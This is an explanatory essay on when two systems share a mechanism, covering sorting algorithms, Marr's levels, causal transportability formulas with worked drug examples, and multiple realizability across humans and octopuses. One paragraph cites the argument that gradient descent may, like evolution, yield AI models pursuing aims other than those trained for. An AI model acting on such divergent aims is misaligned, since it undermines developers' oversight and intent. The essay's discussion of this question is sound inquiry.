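# Level of description and whether two systems share a mechanism

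## What does it mean to say that two systems share a mechanism?

Scientists often study one system to learn about another, as when they test drugs in mice or compare brains with artificial neural networks. Such comparisons rest on a judgement that the two systems work in the same way, or share a mechanism. That judgement depends partly on the systems and partly on the level at which someone describes them. One level of description covers what a system achieves, another covers the steps it goes through, and a third covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Two systems can match at one level and differ at another.

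Two sorting programs, bubble sort and selection sort, show how this happens. Both take a list of numbers and return it in ascending order. Bubble sort compares the first two numbers and swaps them if the left one is larger, then does the same with the second and third, and so on to the end of the list. It repeats this pass until a pass needs no swaps. Selection sort finds the smallest number in the list and swaps it with the first, then does the same with the rest of the list.

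| | Bubble sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| After pass 1 | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| After pass 2 | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| After pass 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Whether these programs share a mechanism depends on the level of description. They have the same function, since their outputs agree for every list, but they use different steps. If both run on the same laptop, they also share hardware. A person who sorts numbered cards on a table by the bubble sort rules matches the laptop running bubble sort in function and in steps, but has almost nothing physically in common with it.

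### Two uses of the word

In the philosophy of science, "mechanism" usually has the meaning that a group of philosophers called the new mechanists have given it since the 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) collects their definitions. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Later authors settled on a less demanding definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. This definition doesn't require regularity, so a process that happens only once can count, and it doesn't require the mechanism to serve a purpose. The greenhouse effect has a mechanism in this sense. Its parts include the sun, the Earth's surface and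 the gases that absorb infrared radiation, and together they keep heat in.

A mechanism of this kind is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, and the choice of phenomenon determines what belongs to it. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, a paper on how philosophers assign functions to mechanisms, uses the heart as its example. Galen thought the heart moved clean blood past waste-carrying blood, so he took its central wall to be a filter. William Harvey thought the heart was a pump, so for him the muscles were the parts that mattered. Neither view includes the heart's colour or the noise it makes in the mechanism. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, concludes that convention enters "partly but ineliminably" into deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type. Its role is only partial because, once someone has chosen to explain the movement of blood,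 convention doesn't determine whether the muscles move it.

The other use comes from causal modelling. A variable is a feature of a system that can take different values and that someone describing the system has chosen to track. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that fixes its value from its direct causes and from noise, meaning influences that the model leaves out:

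X = f_X(direct causes of X, noise)

The function f_X is the mechanism for X. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines mechanisms this way but drops the noise term, because it deals with neural networks and treats them as deterministic. One of its worked examples is bubble sort. Each row of variables in the model holds the list after one more pass. Other variables record the result of each comparison and which number is moving along the list. The mechanism for a comparison variable sets it to "true" if the number on the left is larger and "false" otherwise.

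An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves all the other mechanisms as they are. Feeding a program a chosen input is an intervention, but intervening on the variables between input and output is more revealing. Suppose we pause both sorting programs after the first pass and overwrite the first number with a 9. Bubble sort then starts from 9, 2, 1, 4 and ends at 1, 2, 4, 9. Selection sort has finished with the first position and never returns to it, so 9, 4, 2, 3 becomes 9, 2, 3, 4. This intervention makes the programs' outputs differ, which no choice of input could do.

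Something can be a mechanism in one of these two senses but not in the other. The philosopher Holly Andersen, in *A field guide to mechanisms*, distinguishes five senses in all and finds no substantive meaning common to them. In the causal-model sense, it must be possible to change one mechanism without disturbing the others, a property that philosophers call modularity. Organised parts and activities can lack this property. Andersen takes an example from the philosopher Sandra Mitchell. In up to 30 per cent of experiments in which biologists remove a gene, they see no effect on the organism, apparently because the rest of the genome reorganises and compensates. No set of separately adjustable equations describes these parts and activities. Conversely, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe the nerve impulse in terms of currents through ion channels, and were fitted to data from the giant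 axon of the squid, but Andersen thinks they most likely add up the effects of many mechanisms in the organised-parts sense and correspond to no single one.

From here on, "mechanism" has the causal-model meaning wherever there are explicit variables and interventions, and the looser meaning of organised parts and activities elsewhere, mostly where the subject is biology or the philosophy of mind. The causal-model meaning gives "same mechanism" an exact content. Match up the variables of the two systems, then ask whether the same function assigns a given variable its value from the same causes. (Selection diagrams, which are causal graphs with a mark on each variable whose mechanism may differ between two systems, record the answers.)

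### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme of levels comes from David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who worked on vision. In 1982 he proposed that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it in three ways, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The functional level covers what the device does and why. Marr called this level "computational", a name that misleads many readers because it suggests steps of calculation, which belong to the level below. The cash register adds, and Marr explained why it adds rather than multiplies by appealing to what shoppers expect of prices. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should stay the same if the goods are reordered or paid for in two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr thought that only addition meets all these conditions.

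A description at the algorithmic level covers how the device represents numbers and what steps it takes. To add 37 and 25, a register that works in decimal adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 and writes 6, giving 62. A register that works in binary adds 100101 and 011001, column by column, to get 111110, which is also 62. The choice of representation makes some operations easy and others hard. For example, a power of two is easy to recognize in binary but harder to recognize in decimal, and the reverse is true for a power of ten.

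The implementational level concerns the physical parts. A decimal digit might be represented by the position of a metal wheel with ten notches, or by a pattern of electrical states in a circuit. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the register without using any of its hardware.

A description at one level leaves much open at the level below. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, the thesis that different lower-level kinds can produce the same higher-level kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of choosing the option with the highest expected value. A person might calculate the expected value of every option, pick the option with the best payoff under the most likely outcome, or imagine a few possible outcomes and average them. These procedures will not always select the same option, so saying that they perform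 the same function requires deciding how much error to allow. The philosopher Ron McClamrock (1991) argues in *Marr's Three Levels* that an adding machine that fails only above some astronomically large number is still an adder for all practical purposes, while one that fails above 7 probably is not.

The scheme need not have exactly three levels. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) presents an earlier version that has four, with an extra one between algorithm and hardware.

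### Level and grain

Grain is how finely a description divides the states of a system. A coarse grain groups together states that a fine grain separates. Grain is easy to confuse with level, and McClamrock's main complaint about Marr is that the three-level scheme conflates them. A step down from function to algorithm usually breaks the activity into smaller pieces, but it also changes the kind of description, from the role something plays in the larger system to what it is like in itself.

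The kind of description can change while the grain stays the same, as it does between machine code and assembly language. Machine code is the string of raw numbers on which a processor operates. Assembly language translates those numbers, essentially one for one, into short names for the job each number is doing. That job depends on where the number appears, since the same number can be an instruction at one place in a program and data at another. McClamrock also gives a mechanical example, in which the same air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them.

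Descriptions at the same level can also differ in grain. Both registers run the same algorithm if it is described as adding the columns from the right and carrying whatever overflows. But if the description tracks individual digits, they run different algorithms, because one works through two columns and the other through six.

Geiger and colleagues coarsen their model of bubble sort in stages. They first drop the variables for the separate comparisons, then merge all the passes into one variable for each position in the list, and finally keep only the sorted values. The last model has no steps, so selection sort would fit it equally well. Coarsening has turned a description of an algorithm into a description of a function, which may be why people so often treat level and grain as the same thing.

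McClamrock's repair is to let the number of algorithmic levels vary from system to system. A computer that runs one simulated machine inside another has several. At each level, one can ask what the steps are, what role they play in the whole, and what carries them out. The new mechanists use "level" differently. For them, one item is at a lower level than another when it is a working part of the other, and such levels exist only inside a particular mechanism. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, warn of a "considerable danger of equivocation" between this notion and others, such as size. In what follows, "level" on its own has Marr's sense.

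### Evolution, human learning and gradient descent

Evolution by natural selection changes the make-up of a population. Individuals differ, and they inherit some of their differences. Those whose traits help them survive and reproduce leave more offspring on average, so the genetic variants behind those traits become more common. Mutation and recombination supply new variants, whether or not the variants are useful. The unit of time is the generation, which lasts well under an hour for some bacteria and decades for humans. Complex organs have taken millions of years to evolve.

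Human learning changes a single person. Much of the change is in the strength of the connections between nerve cells. Experience drives it, including reward, surprise, practice and instruction, and it takes anywhere from seconds to decades. People pass on what they have learned by teaching and example, since learning does not rewrite the genes their children inherit.

Gradient descent changes the parameters of a mathematical model, which in a large language model are billions of numbers. A loss function measures the model's error on some data. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, and the training program repeatedly moves all the parameters a small step downhill:

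new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient of the loss)

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how developers usually train a language model. They first train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in very large amounts of text. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions, to give answers that human raters prefer, and to reason before it responds. Training takes many thousands of steps, over weeks or months for a large model.

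### Why the judgement matters

A finding about one system is evidence about another only to the extent that the mechanisms behind the finding are the same in both. Which mechanisms matter depends on the finding. Bubble sort stops after 999 comparisons if a list of 1,000 numbers is already in order, while plain selection sort makes 499,500 comparisons whatever the order. Someone who finds that bubble sort handles ordered lists quickly on a laptop can therefore expect the same of the person sorting cards by bubble sort, but not of selection sort on the same laptop. If they find instead that the laptop overheats after an hour of sorting, they can expect the same when it runs selection sort, but they have learned nothing about the person.

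Psychologists have run into this problem when testing language models. In one test for children, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child has to work out what that person will believe is inside. A correct answer is a sign of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others think. Keller and Eisenmann report that Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 could pass such tests but then fail when the bag was transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. The model's passes therefore did not support the conclusion that a child's would. But it does not follow that the model handled beliefs in a wholly different way. In 2025 Pi and colleagues traced many errors on these altered tests to a failure to infer that someone can see into a transparent bag, and many of the errors went away when the text stated this explicitly.

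We can draw some inferences from one system to another even if they have very little in common. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a prediction that rests on the training objective alone and requires no knowledge of the model's internal steps. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is itself a likely piece of text. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

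Arguments from evolution to AI usually depend on more than a functional similarity. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it produced humans who want many other things and use contraception. Some people infer that gradient descent, which favours a low loss, will likewise produce models with aims other than the one their developers trained for. Both processes improve a score, which makes them similar at the functional level, but the inference holds only if whatever caused the mismatch in humans is also present in gradient descent.

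## How can two systems share a mechanism under one set of variables and not under another?

Transportability is the question of whether a causal finding from one system, the source, holds in another, the target, given what researchers know about where the two systems' mechanisms differ. In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim's *External Validity* (2014), doctors in Los Angeles run a randomised trial and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. Doctors in New York, where people are older on average, have records of their own population but no experiment. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the New York doctors can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by the ages of New Yorkers.

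This works because the cities share the mechanism for how people respond to treatment at a given age but differ in the one that determines people's ages. Each mechanism in a causal model determines one variable, so which mechanisms two systems share depends on which variables the model contains.

### Marks on a causal graph

A selection diagram starts from a causal graph that both systems share, with an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes. The researcher then marks each variable that may get its value differently in the two systems, by drawing a small square with an arrow into it. The difference can be in the function or in the distribution of the noise. In the trial example, age gets a mark and the outcome doesn't.

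Adding a mark commits the researcher to very little. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012), a lecture, puts marks where a difference exists, but Pearl's later papers with Bareinboim put them wherever one might exist. A researcher who leaves a mark out assumes more, namely that the same rule and the same noise produce the variable in both systems. If every variable has a mark, the source experiment doesn't help, and researchers have to work out the effect from target data alone. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers usually prefer "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and want them to state these assumptions of sameness openly.

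The method assumes that both systems have the same variables with the same arrows between them. As Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) explain in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, each equation must have the same arguments in both systems, though its form may vary arbitrarily. The method also assumes knowledge of which mechanisms may differ, and data on the chosen variables may not provide that knowledge.

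Suppose the Los Angeles trial recorded people's language skills instead of their age, and that skills don't affect the treatment or the outcome but are correlated with age, which does. New Yorkers have different skill scores. If this is only because they learn languages younger, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the overall Los Angeles result holds in New York unchanged. If it is because New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The same statistics on treatment, skills and outcome are consistent with both explanations.

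In the first of these stories, New York and Los Angeles share a response to the treatment if the model describes people by age, but not if it describes them by language skill. People of the same age respond alike in both cities, but people with the same language-skill score respond differently, because the same score goes with a different age in each city.

### The transport formula

Sometimes the systems differ at a variable M that lies on the path from the treatment X to the outcome Y. Doctors often measure such a variable because Y is slow or expensive to observe, as when they track cholesterol in place of heart disease. If only M's mechanism may differ, the effect of X in the target is

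P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(y | do(x), m) × P\*(m | x)

The star stands for the target, and the sum runs over the values of M. The first factor comes from the experiment on the source, and the second from observing how M varies with X in the target.

Bareinboim and Pearl derive the formula in three steps:

1. Split the target effect according to the value of M, which the laws of probability always allow. This gives P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P\*(y | do(x), m) × P\*(m | do(x)).
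2. Replace P\*(m | do(x)) with P\*(m | x). This requires that X and M have no hidden common cause, so that M is distributed in the same way among people who happen to have X = x as among people whom an experimenter gives X = x.
3. Replace P\*(y | do(x), m) with P(y | do(x), m). This requires that, once an experimenter has set X and we know M, learning which system we are looking at tells us nothing more about Y.

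Pearl and Bareinboim call M "S-admissible" when it meets the condition in step 3. The condition fails if Y has its own mark or if a hidden factor affects both M and Y. A hidden common cause of X and Y doesn't violate the condition, because the source experiment sets X. The condition can also hold when X affects Y directly as well as through M. If X and M have a hidden common cause, researchers can still use the formula by running a second experiment in the target that measures only M, which is usually cheaper than waiting for Y.

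The data must also meet a requirement, which *Variable selection for transportability* (Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues, 2019) states for variables measured before treatment: any combination of values that occurs in the target must have some chance of occurring in the source, under each treatment. The requirement also applies to M. If M was never 1 among treated people in the source, the experiment gives no estimate of what happens to Y when treated people have M = 1.

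For other arrangements of marks and hidden causes, the formula is different or does not exist. Bareinboim and Pearl provide an algorithm that finds a formula whenever one exists.

### One source and three targets

Let X be whether a patient takes a drug, M whether the patient's cholesterol falls, and Y whether the patient stays free of heart disease for ten years. Each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. X affects Y only through M, and there are no hidden common causes. The table gives invented probabilities for a source population and three targets.

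| | M = 1 if X = 1 | M = 1 if X = 0 | Y = 1 if M = 1 | Y = 1 if M = 0 | Effect of X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| Target A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Target B | 1 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Target C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.48 |

In the source, a patient who takes the drug stays healthy with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Without the drug, that probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the drug raises it by 0.48.

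In target A the drug is worse at lowering cholesterol, and nothing else has changed. A researcher whose model contains only X and Y can compare just one mechanism, apart from whatever determines who takes the drug. That mechanism differs, since patients on the drug now stay healthy with probability 0.50 instead of 0.74. The researcher therefore has to mark Y as differing, which makes the source experiment useless, and can learn the effect only by following patients in the target for ten years. Even that would fail if a hidden factor, such as wealth, influenced both who takes the drug and who stays healthy, because no transport formula exists for that diagram, as Pearl and Bareinboim show.

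A researcher who includes M sees two mechanisms, and only the one that determines M differs between the populations. The researcher therefore only needs to record how often cholesterol falls in the target population, with and without the drug, and doesn't have to wait ten years. The formula then gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 with the drug and 0.26 without it, an effect of 0.24. The finer model separates the mechanism the populations share from the one they don't, while the coarser model had merged the two.

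Target B is the opposite case. Cholesterol falls in everyone who takes the drug and in nobody else, but the fall gives less protection than in the source. Both finer mechanisms differ from those in the source, so M and Y both need marks. Yet the probabilities of staying healthy are the same as in the source, 0.74 with the drug and 0.26 without it, so the mechanism is the same in a model with only X and Y. Such an exact cancellation would normally be a coincidence, but the kind of compensation biologists see after removing a gene could produce a near cancellation.

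Adding detail can therefore make a prediction worse. If a researcher includes M but wrongly assumes that Y's mechanism is the same in target B, the formula predicts an effect of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A researcher who left out cholesterol and assumed that the drug works as it did in the source would get the right answer, 0.48.

In target C, the laboratory records a 1 when cholesterol has *not* fallen. The patients are no different from those in the source, but this coding changes every number in both mechanisms, so the populations appear to have nothing in common when their figures are compared. If the researcher leaves Y unmarked and applies the formula anyway, it predicts an effect of −0.48, as though the drug caused heart disease. Replacing M with 1 − M makes both mechanisms match the source exactly. No relabelling of M would do this for target B, where cholesterol plays a different part.

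Selection diagrams don't prevent the mistake in target C, because they start from variables that someone has already matched up. The mistake is easy to spot when M is a laboratory result with a written definition, but harder when M is a pattern of activity in a brain or an artificial neural network.

### The finding decides which comparison matters

Target B and the source share a mechanism under one choice of variables and not under another. This doesn't make sharing a mechanism a matter of taste, because there is a definite answer about whether any particular finding carries over.

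The drug adds 0.48 to the chance of staying healthy in both populations. If doctors lowered cholesterol in some other way, perhaps by diet (the intervention do(M = 1)), 90 per cent of patients would stay healthy in the source but only 74 per cent in target B. The differences inside target B matter to someone who wants to design a better drug, though not to someone who only wants to know what this one does.

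Target A reverses the pattern, so the finding about diet carries over unchanged and the finding about the drug needs adjusting. In each case, the result depends on whether the systems differ somewhere between the intervention and the outcome, and whether those differences change the overall effect. Differences elsewhere often don't matter. For instance, Pearl and Bareinboim prove that one can ignore any mark on X itself. Two populations may differ greatly in who chooses to take a drug, but an experimenter who assigns the drug at random removes that difference.

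Whether a finding carries over also depends on how it is expressed. Suppose a system matches the source except that both probabilities for Y are 0.05 higher, at 0.95 and 0.15. The chance of staying healthy becomes 0.79 with the drug and 0.31 without it. The difference is still 0.48, but the ratio drops from about 2.8 to about 2.5. So even though Y's mechanism has changed, the finding carries over if it is stated as a difference, but not if it is stated as a ratio.

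Mehrotra and colleagues give a larger example of this kind, an imagined Finnish trial of a programme to prevent cognitive decline, whose results someone wants to apply in the United States. Blood pressure and a gene variant both affect decline, and both may be distributed differently in the two countries. In their equations, the programme lowers the risk by 40 percentage points for people with high blood pressure and by 0.1 points for everyone else, whatever their genes. Researchers therefore need to adjust only for blood pressure to carry over the difference in risk, but they must also adjust for the gene to carry over the risk ratio, or the risk with or without the programme.

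*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) states the general rule that carrying over outcomes requires adjusting for every variable that differs between the populations and helps to predict the outcome. For some measures of effect, including the risk difference, it is enough to adjust for the variables that differ and also change the size of the effect. Mehrotra and colleagues caution that to use this shorter list, researchers have to know the form of the equation for the outcome, which they may find hard to justify. Without this knowledge, it is safer to adjust for everything that the selection diagram requires.

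### One map for every intervention

Pearl and Bareinboim's method handles one finding at a time. In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) seek a single map from source states to target states that reproduces the target's behaviour under every intervention of interest. They treat this as a special case of causal abstraction, which normally relates a detailed causal model to a coarser one whose interventions have matching effects. In their case, both models have the same variables at the same level of detail.

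The task is hard because a single map must work for every intervention. For any one intervention a map always exists, since it can ignore the source state and draw a result at random from the target's distribution. Felekis and colleagues prove exactly when there is a single map that translates each variable separately and leaves unchanged the variables whose mechanisms haven't changed. The test goes through the causal graph from causes to effects. At each variable, the translated values must depend on the translated values of its direct causes in the same way as in the target. If the variables have finitely many values, each step checks whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. Where hidden causes link several variables, the theorem treats those variables as one block and excludes interventions on only part of a block that may have changed.

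If a map of this kind exists, every finding about those interventions transports together. But each finding can transport separately even when no single map carries them all, a shortfall that Felekis and colleagues call the compatibility gap. In target A, the finding about the drug transports by the formula, and the finding about diet transports unchanged. But a map that covers interventions on both X and M has to send M = 1 to M = 1 and M = 0 to M = 0, or it would get the interventions on M wrong. Because it can't alter M, cholesterol would still fall in 80 per cent of patients on the drug under this map, when the figure in target A is 50 per cent.

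The test also depends on how the values are labeled. In target C, swapping the two values of M is a perfect map if the only interventions are on X. The map fails once the list includes interventions on M, because the framework assumes that do(M = 1) is the same action in both systems. Someone therefore has to correct the labels before running the test with those interventions.

Often no exact map exists, and the more practical part of the paper deals with this case. Researchers can use the standard theory to find out whether a formula exists and, if so, what it is, but the theory doesn't help when there is no formula or no target data to put into one. Felekis and colleagues instead calculate an interval that contains the true effect, provided the target differs from the source by no more than a stated amount.

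In the binary example, suppose nobody has measured cholesterol in the target, but doctors are confident that the drug lowers it in at least half of the patients who take it, and that everything else is the same as in the source. The drug's effect must then be between 0.24 and 0.64. This range is much less precise than the single value a formula would give, but it is entirely above zero, which is enough to conclude that the drug helps.

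Their own method applies to linear models. The user states which mechanisms may change and by how much, and the program searches for the map that performs best on the worst-case target within those limits. The width of the interval depends on the map's distortion and on how much the mechanisms and the noise are permitted to change. They calculate one interval that is valid for many kinds of question and a narrower one for questions about averages.

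One of their tests uses a diagram in which X and Y share a hidden cause and the mechanism for Y has changed. Pearl and Bareinboim showed that no formula exists for this diagram. They told the program that the effect of X on Y would rise by about 0.5, which was exactly the true change, and the narrower interval then contained the right answer for both values of X. When they kept the same small limit but didn't specify a direction, the interval missed the right answer for one of the two values. Its upper end was 1.72, and the true value was 1.80.

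A test on real data, about the effect of tree cover on dissolved oxygen in streams around Portland, went less well. The target was one stream, Fanno Creek. Nobody had experimented on the trees, so the reference answers came from a linear model fitted to the other streams and applied to the creek's environmental conditions. Felekis and colleagues set the limit to the value at which the translated source best matched ordinary observations of the creek. This gave 0.2, but the actual shift was 1.165 on the same scale, and the narrower interval missed the reference answer at all four levels of tree cover. It contained all four when they raised the limit to 2, so the guarantee held only for a limit that they had not chosen from the creek's data.

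Felekis and colleagues acknowledge that they need an accurate causal graph and that they treat the source model as correct, so the intervals don't account for any error in estimating it. The intervals replace exact knowledge of the size of a difference with a bound on it. But like Pearl and Bareinboim, they still require that the two systems have the same variables and that the researcher knows which variables correspond and which mechanisms may differ.

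## Does the argument from multiple realizability depend on the grain of comparison?

Philosophers of mind have trouble matching up variables when they compare a person in pain with an octopus in pain. The two may count as being in the same state if we describe their behaviour, since both try to get away from whatever is hurting them, but they may not if we describe their cells and circuits, since their nervous systems are built very differently.

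Hilary Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) compares species to argue against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. If pain is a brain state, Putnam argued, there must be a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. He admitted that such a state might exist, since octopuses and mammals had separately evolved eyes that he considered virtually identical in structure. But the theory covers every mental state, so a single counterexample would refute it. He thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one state, perhaps hunger, has different physical correlates in a mammal and an octopus.

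The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. For at least some mental kinds, distinct physical kinds can realize the same mental kind.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, then it is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and recent critics have mostly attacked the first premise. They usually ask about actual cases of multiple *realization*, not about what might be possible in robots or aliens. A defender of the brain-state theory could reply that "the human state or the octopus state" is one physical state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, defined by how it combines with sensory input to produce other states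 and behaviour.

In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended Putnam's argument to all the "special sciences", meaning every science except fundamental physics. As he understood reduction, reducing economics to physics would require a law linking each economic kind to a physical kind. But people have paid with shell beads, banknotes and cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. The physical side of a law about money would be a long list joined by "or", and Fodor thought it very unlikely that such a list would appear in any law of physics. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, quote his conclusion that there are special sciences "because of the way the world is put together", not because of limits on human knowledge.

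### The grain objection

Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that the first premise owes its plausibility to a mismatch. Philosophers use a broad criterion when they judge that a person and an octopus are in the same mental state, and a fine one when they judge that the two brain states differ. Applied to hunger, there are four possible combinations:

| | Brains described coarsely | Brains described finely |
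|---|---|---|
| **Minds described coarsely** | One mental kind, one brain kind | One mental kind, two brain kinds |
| **Minds described finely** | Two mental kinds, one brain kind | Two mental kinds, two brain kinds |

Hunger in humans and octopuses looks like multiple realization only if we describe the hunger coarsely and the brain activity finely. If both descriptions are coarse, the two species share hunger and also share a kind of brain activity. If both are fine, their brain activity differs, but so does their hunger, since they look for different foods in different ways.

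Putnam's paper gives this diagnosis some support. He expected hunger and thirst to work similarly across species only "within wide and ill-defined limits", but he required the brain states to match in their physics and chemistry.

Even so, using the same grain on both sides doesn't guarantee a one-to-one match. Suppose we sort humans, mice, octopuses and clams first by whether they can learn a maze, and then by whether they are vertebrates or molluscs. Octopuses go with humans and mice in the first sorting and with clams in the second. Each sorting has two groups, yet maze learning occurs in both vertebrate and molluscan nervous systems. The objection therefore needs evidence that psychological and neural boundaries fall in the same places.

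### Evidence from brain mapping

Bechtel and Mundale's conference version of *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997) looks for this evidence in how neuroscientists divide the brain. Korbinian Brodmann published one of the best-known maps in 1909. He drew borders where the cell types or the thickness of the cell layers changed in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and found 47 areas in humans. He compared 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to areas he took to correspond. His criteria were anatomical, but he wrote that his ultimate goal was a theory of function.

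Later maps are finer and depend more on function. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque monkey. Brodmann's criterion, cell structure, helped to identify only a minority of them. About half contain an orderly map of the visual field, which helped to identify them, and patterns of connection helped to identify almost all. Although the experiments were on monkeys, the aim was to understand human vision.

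Anatomy has also changed psychological theories. In the early 1980s Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin used the effects of brain damage in monkeys to distinguish a pathway that processes what an object is from another that processes where it is. Bechtel and Mundale doubt that anyone would have proposed this division from behaviour alone. The division was too simple, because the pathways exchange a lot of information, but it still helped researchers break vision into separate tasks.

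Brain scans provide another kind of evidence. Researchers fit scans from different people onto a standard brain and average them. Clear patterns remain in the average, which we would not expect if each person used a different part of the brain for the same task.

This is good evidence that people's brains are alike, and that monkey brains resemble human ones. It is much weaker evidence about octopuses. Mammals inherited much of their brain structure from a common ancestor, so we would expect their brains to be similar. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro pointed out in 2008 that a proper test would compare very different brains that produce similar vision.

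Averaging can also hide variation. Carrie Figdor notes that scans often show activity in different areas when different people do the same task, or even when one person repeats it. Neuroscientists call it "degeneracy" when structurally different parts do the same job. Figdor takes their use of this concept as evidence that they don't assume that multiple realization is false.

Even if a function always occurs in the same brain area, the neurons there may carry it out in different ways. Kenneth Aizawa, a philosopher who defends multiple realization, makes this point about V1, the first visual area of the cortex, in the blog post *Brain lesions and multiple realization*. There might be many ways to assemble neurons into tissue that does V1's job, and a map showing only V1's borders would not distinguish them.

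### What would it mean for the grain to match?

For mental states, it is fairly clear what a finer grain is. Trichromatic vision, which uses three types of colour receptor, is a kind of colour vision, and colour vision is a kind of vision. In *What is "the grain problem"?* (2007), Aizawa asks what the corresponding series would be for the brain. The series "brain, visual cortex, V1" doesn't work, because V1 is a part of the visual cortex, not a kind of visual cortex.

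One suggestion from readers of the post was a series that narrows from any visual processing beyond the retina, to processing in the "what" pathway, to processing in V4, an area on that pathway. But this series uses primate anatomy, and octopuses have no V4. Aizawa replied that Bechtel and Mundale need a series that begins broadly enough to include human and octopus hunger and ends with one person's hunger at one moment.

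The other suggestion was that a coarse brain state might be a statistical property of a network. The neurons that control an arm movement may have different positions and connections in different brains, while their combined activity still represents the intended direction in the same way. Aizawa doubted that this was a coarser version of the same description. Describing what the neurons represent seems to change the level as well as the grain.

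John Zerilli went further in 2017 and argued that the demand for a consistent grain is impossible to follow. He also thought it misleading, because it suggests that following it would almost certainly show that mental and brain states are identical. In his view, the debate needs a principled way to decide which differences between two individuals matter.

Comparing systems at a finer grain can reveal similarities as well as differences. The philosopher John Bickle gives an example from research on memory. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice have very different brains, but all three use the same molecular signalling pathway to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. By altering one protein in this pathway, experimenters have bred animals that form short-term memories normally but cannot make them last. Aizawa replied that the proteins in the pathway, and the DNA that codes for them, vary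 between species. So the animals differ in their circuits, match in their signalling pathway, and differ again in the exact make-up of their proteins.

### Tests for a genuinely different realizer

Shapiro proposed in 2000 that two realizers count as different only if they differ in properties that are causally relevant to the function. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork. A corkscrew that uses a lever and one that uses gears would be better candidates for different realizations.

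He then posed a dilemma. If two systems share most of the relevant properties, they are the same realization. If they share few, few laws apply to both, and those that do are "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. In that case, science gains little by treating the systems as one kind.

Octopus and human eyes are a test case because both are camera eyes, in which a single lens casts an image onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells. In a 2004 defence of Bechtel and Mundale, Mark Couch argued that anyone who claims multiple realization has to show both that the physical states are of different kinds and that the functions are the same. He applied this to octopus and primate eyes, which have different pigments, retinas and ways of focusing, and so respond to different light and at different speeds. Couch concluded that their functions are only similar. Putnam had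 called octopus and mammal eyes virtually identical, which makes sense only at a much coarser grain.

If we look only at focusing, Shapiro's test gives a less clear result. An octopus focuses by moving its lens towards or away from the retina, and a human by changing the shape of the lens. For an idealised thin lens, the relation is

1/f = 1/u + 1/v

where f is the focal length of the lens, u is the distance from the object to the lens, and v is the distance from the lens to the sharp image. When an object comes closer, u falls. The octopus compensates by increasing v, and the human by reducing f. This difference is causally relevant to focusing, so the eyes pass the first part of the test.

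They also share a law that is far from dull. The equation implies, for instance, that an eye has to adjust much more when an object moves from one metre away to half a metre than when it moves from ten metres to nine and a half. A defender of Shapiro could reply that the law shows that both eyes focus in the same way. They do if focusing in the same way means satisfying the equation, but not if it means changing the same term in it. Causal relevance rules out colour and many other irrelevant properties, but it doesn't determine which grain of comparison to use.

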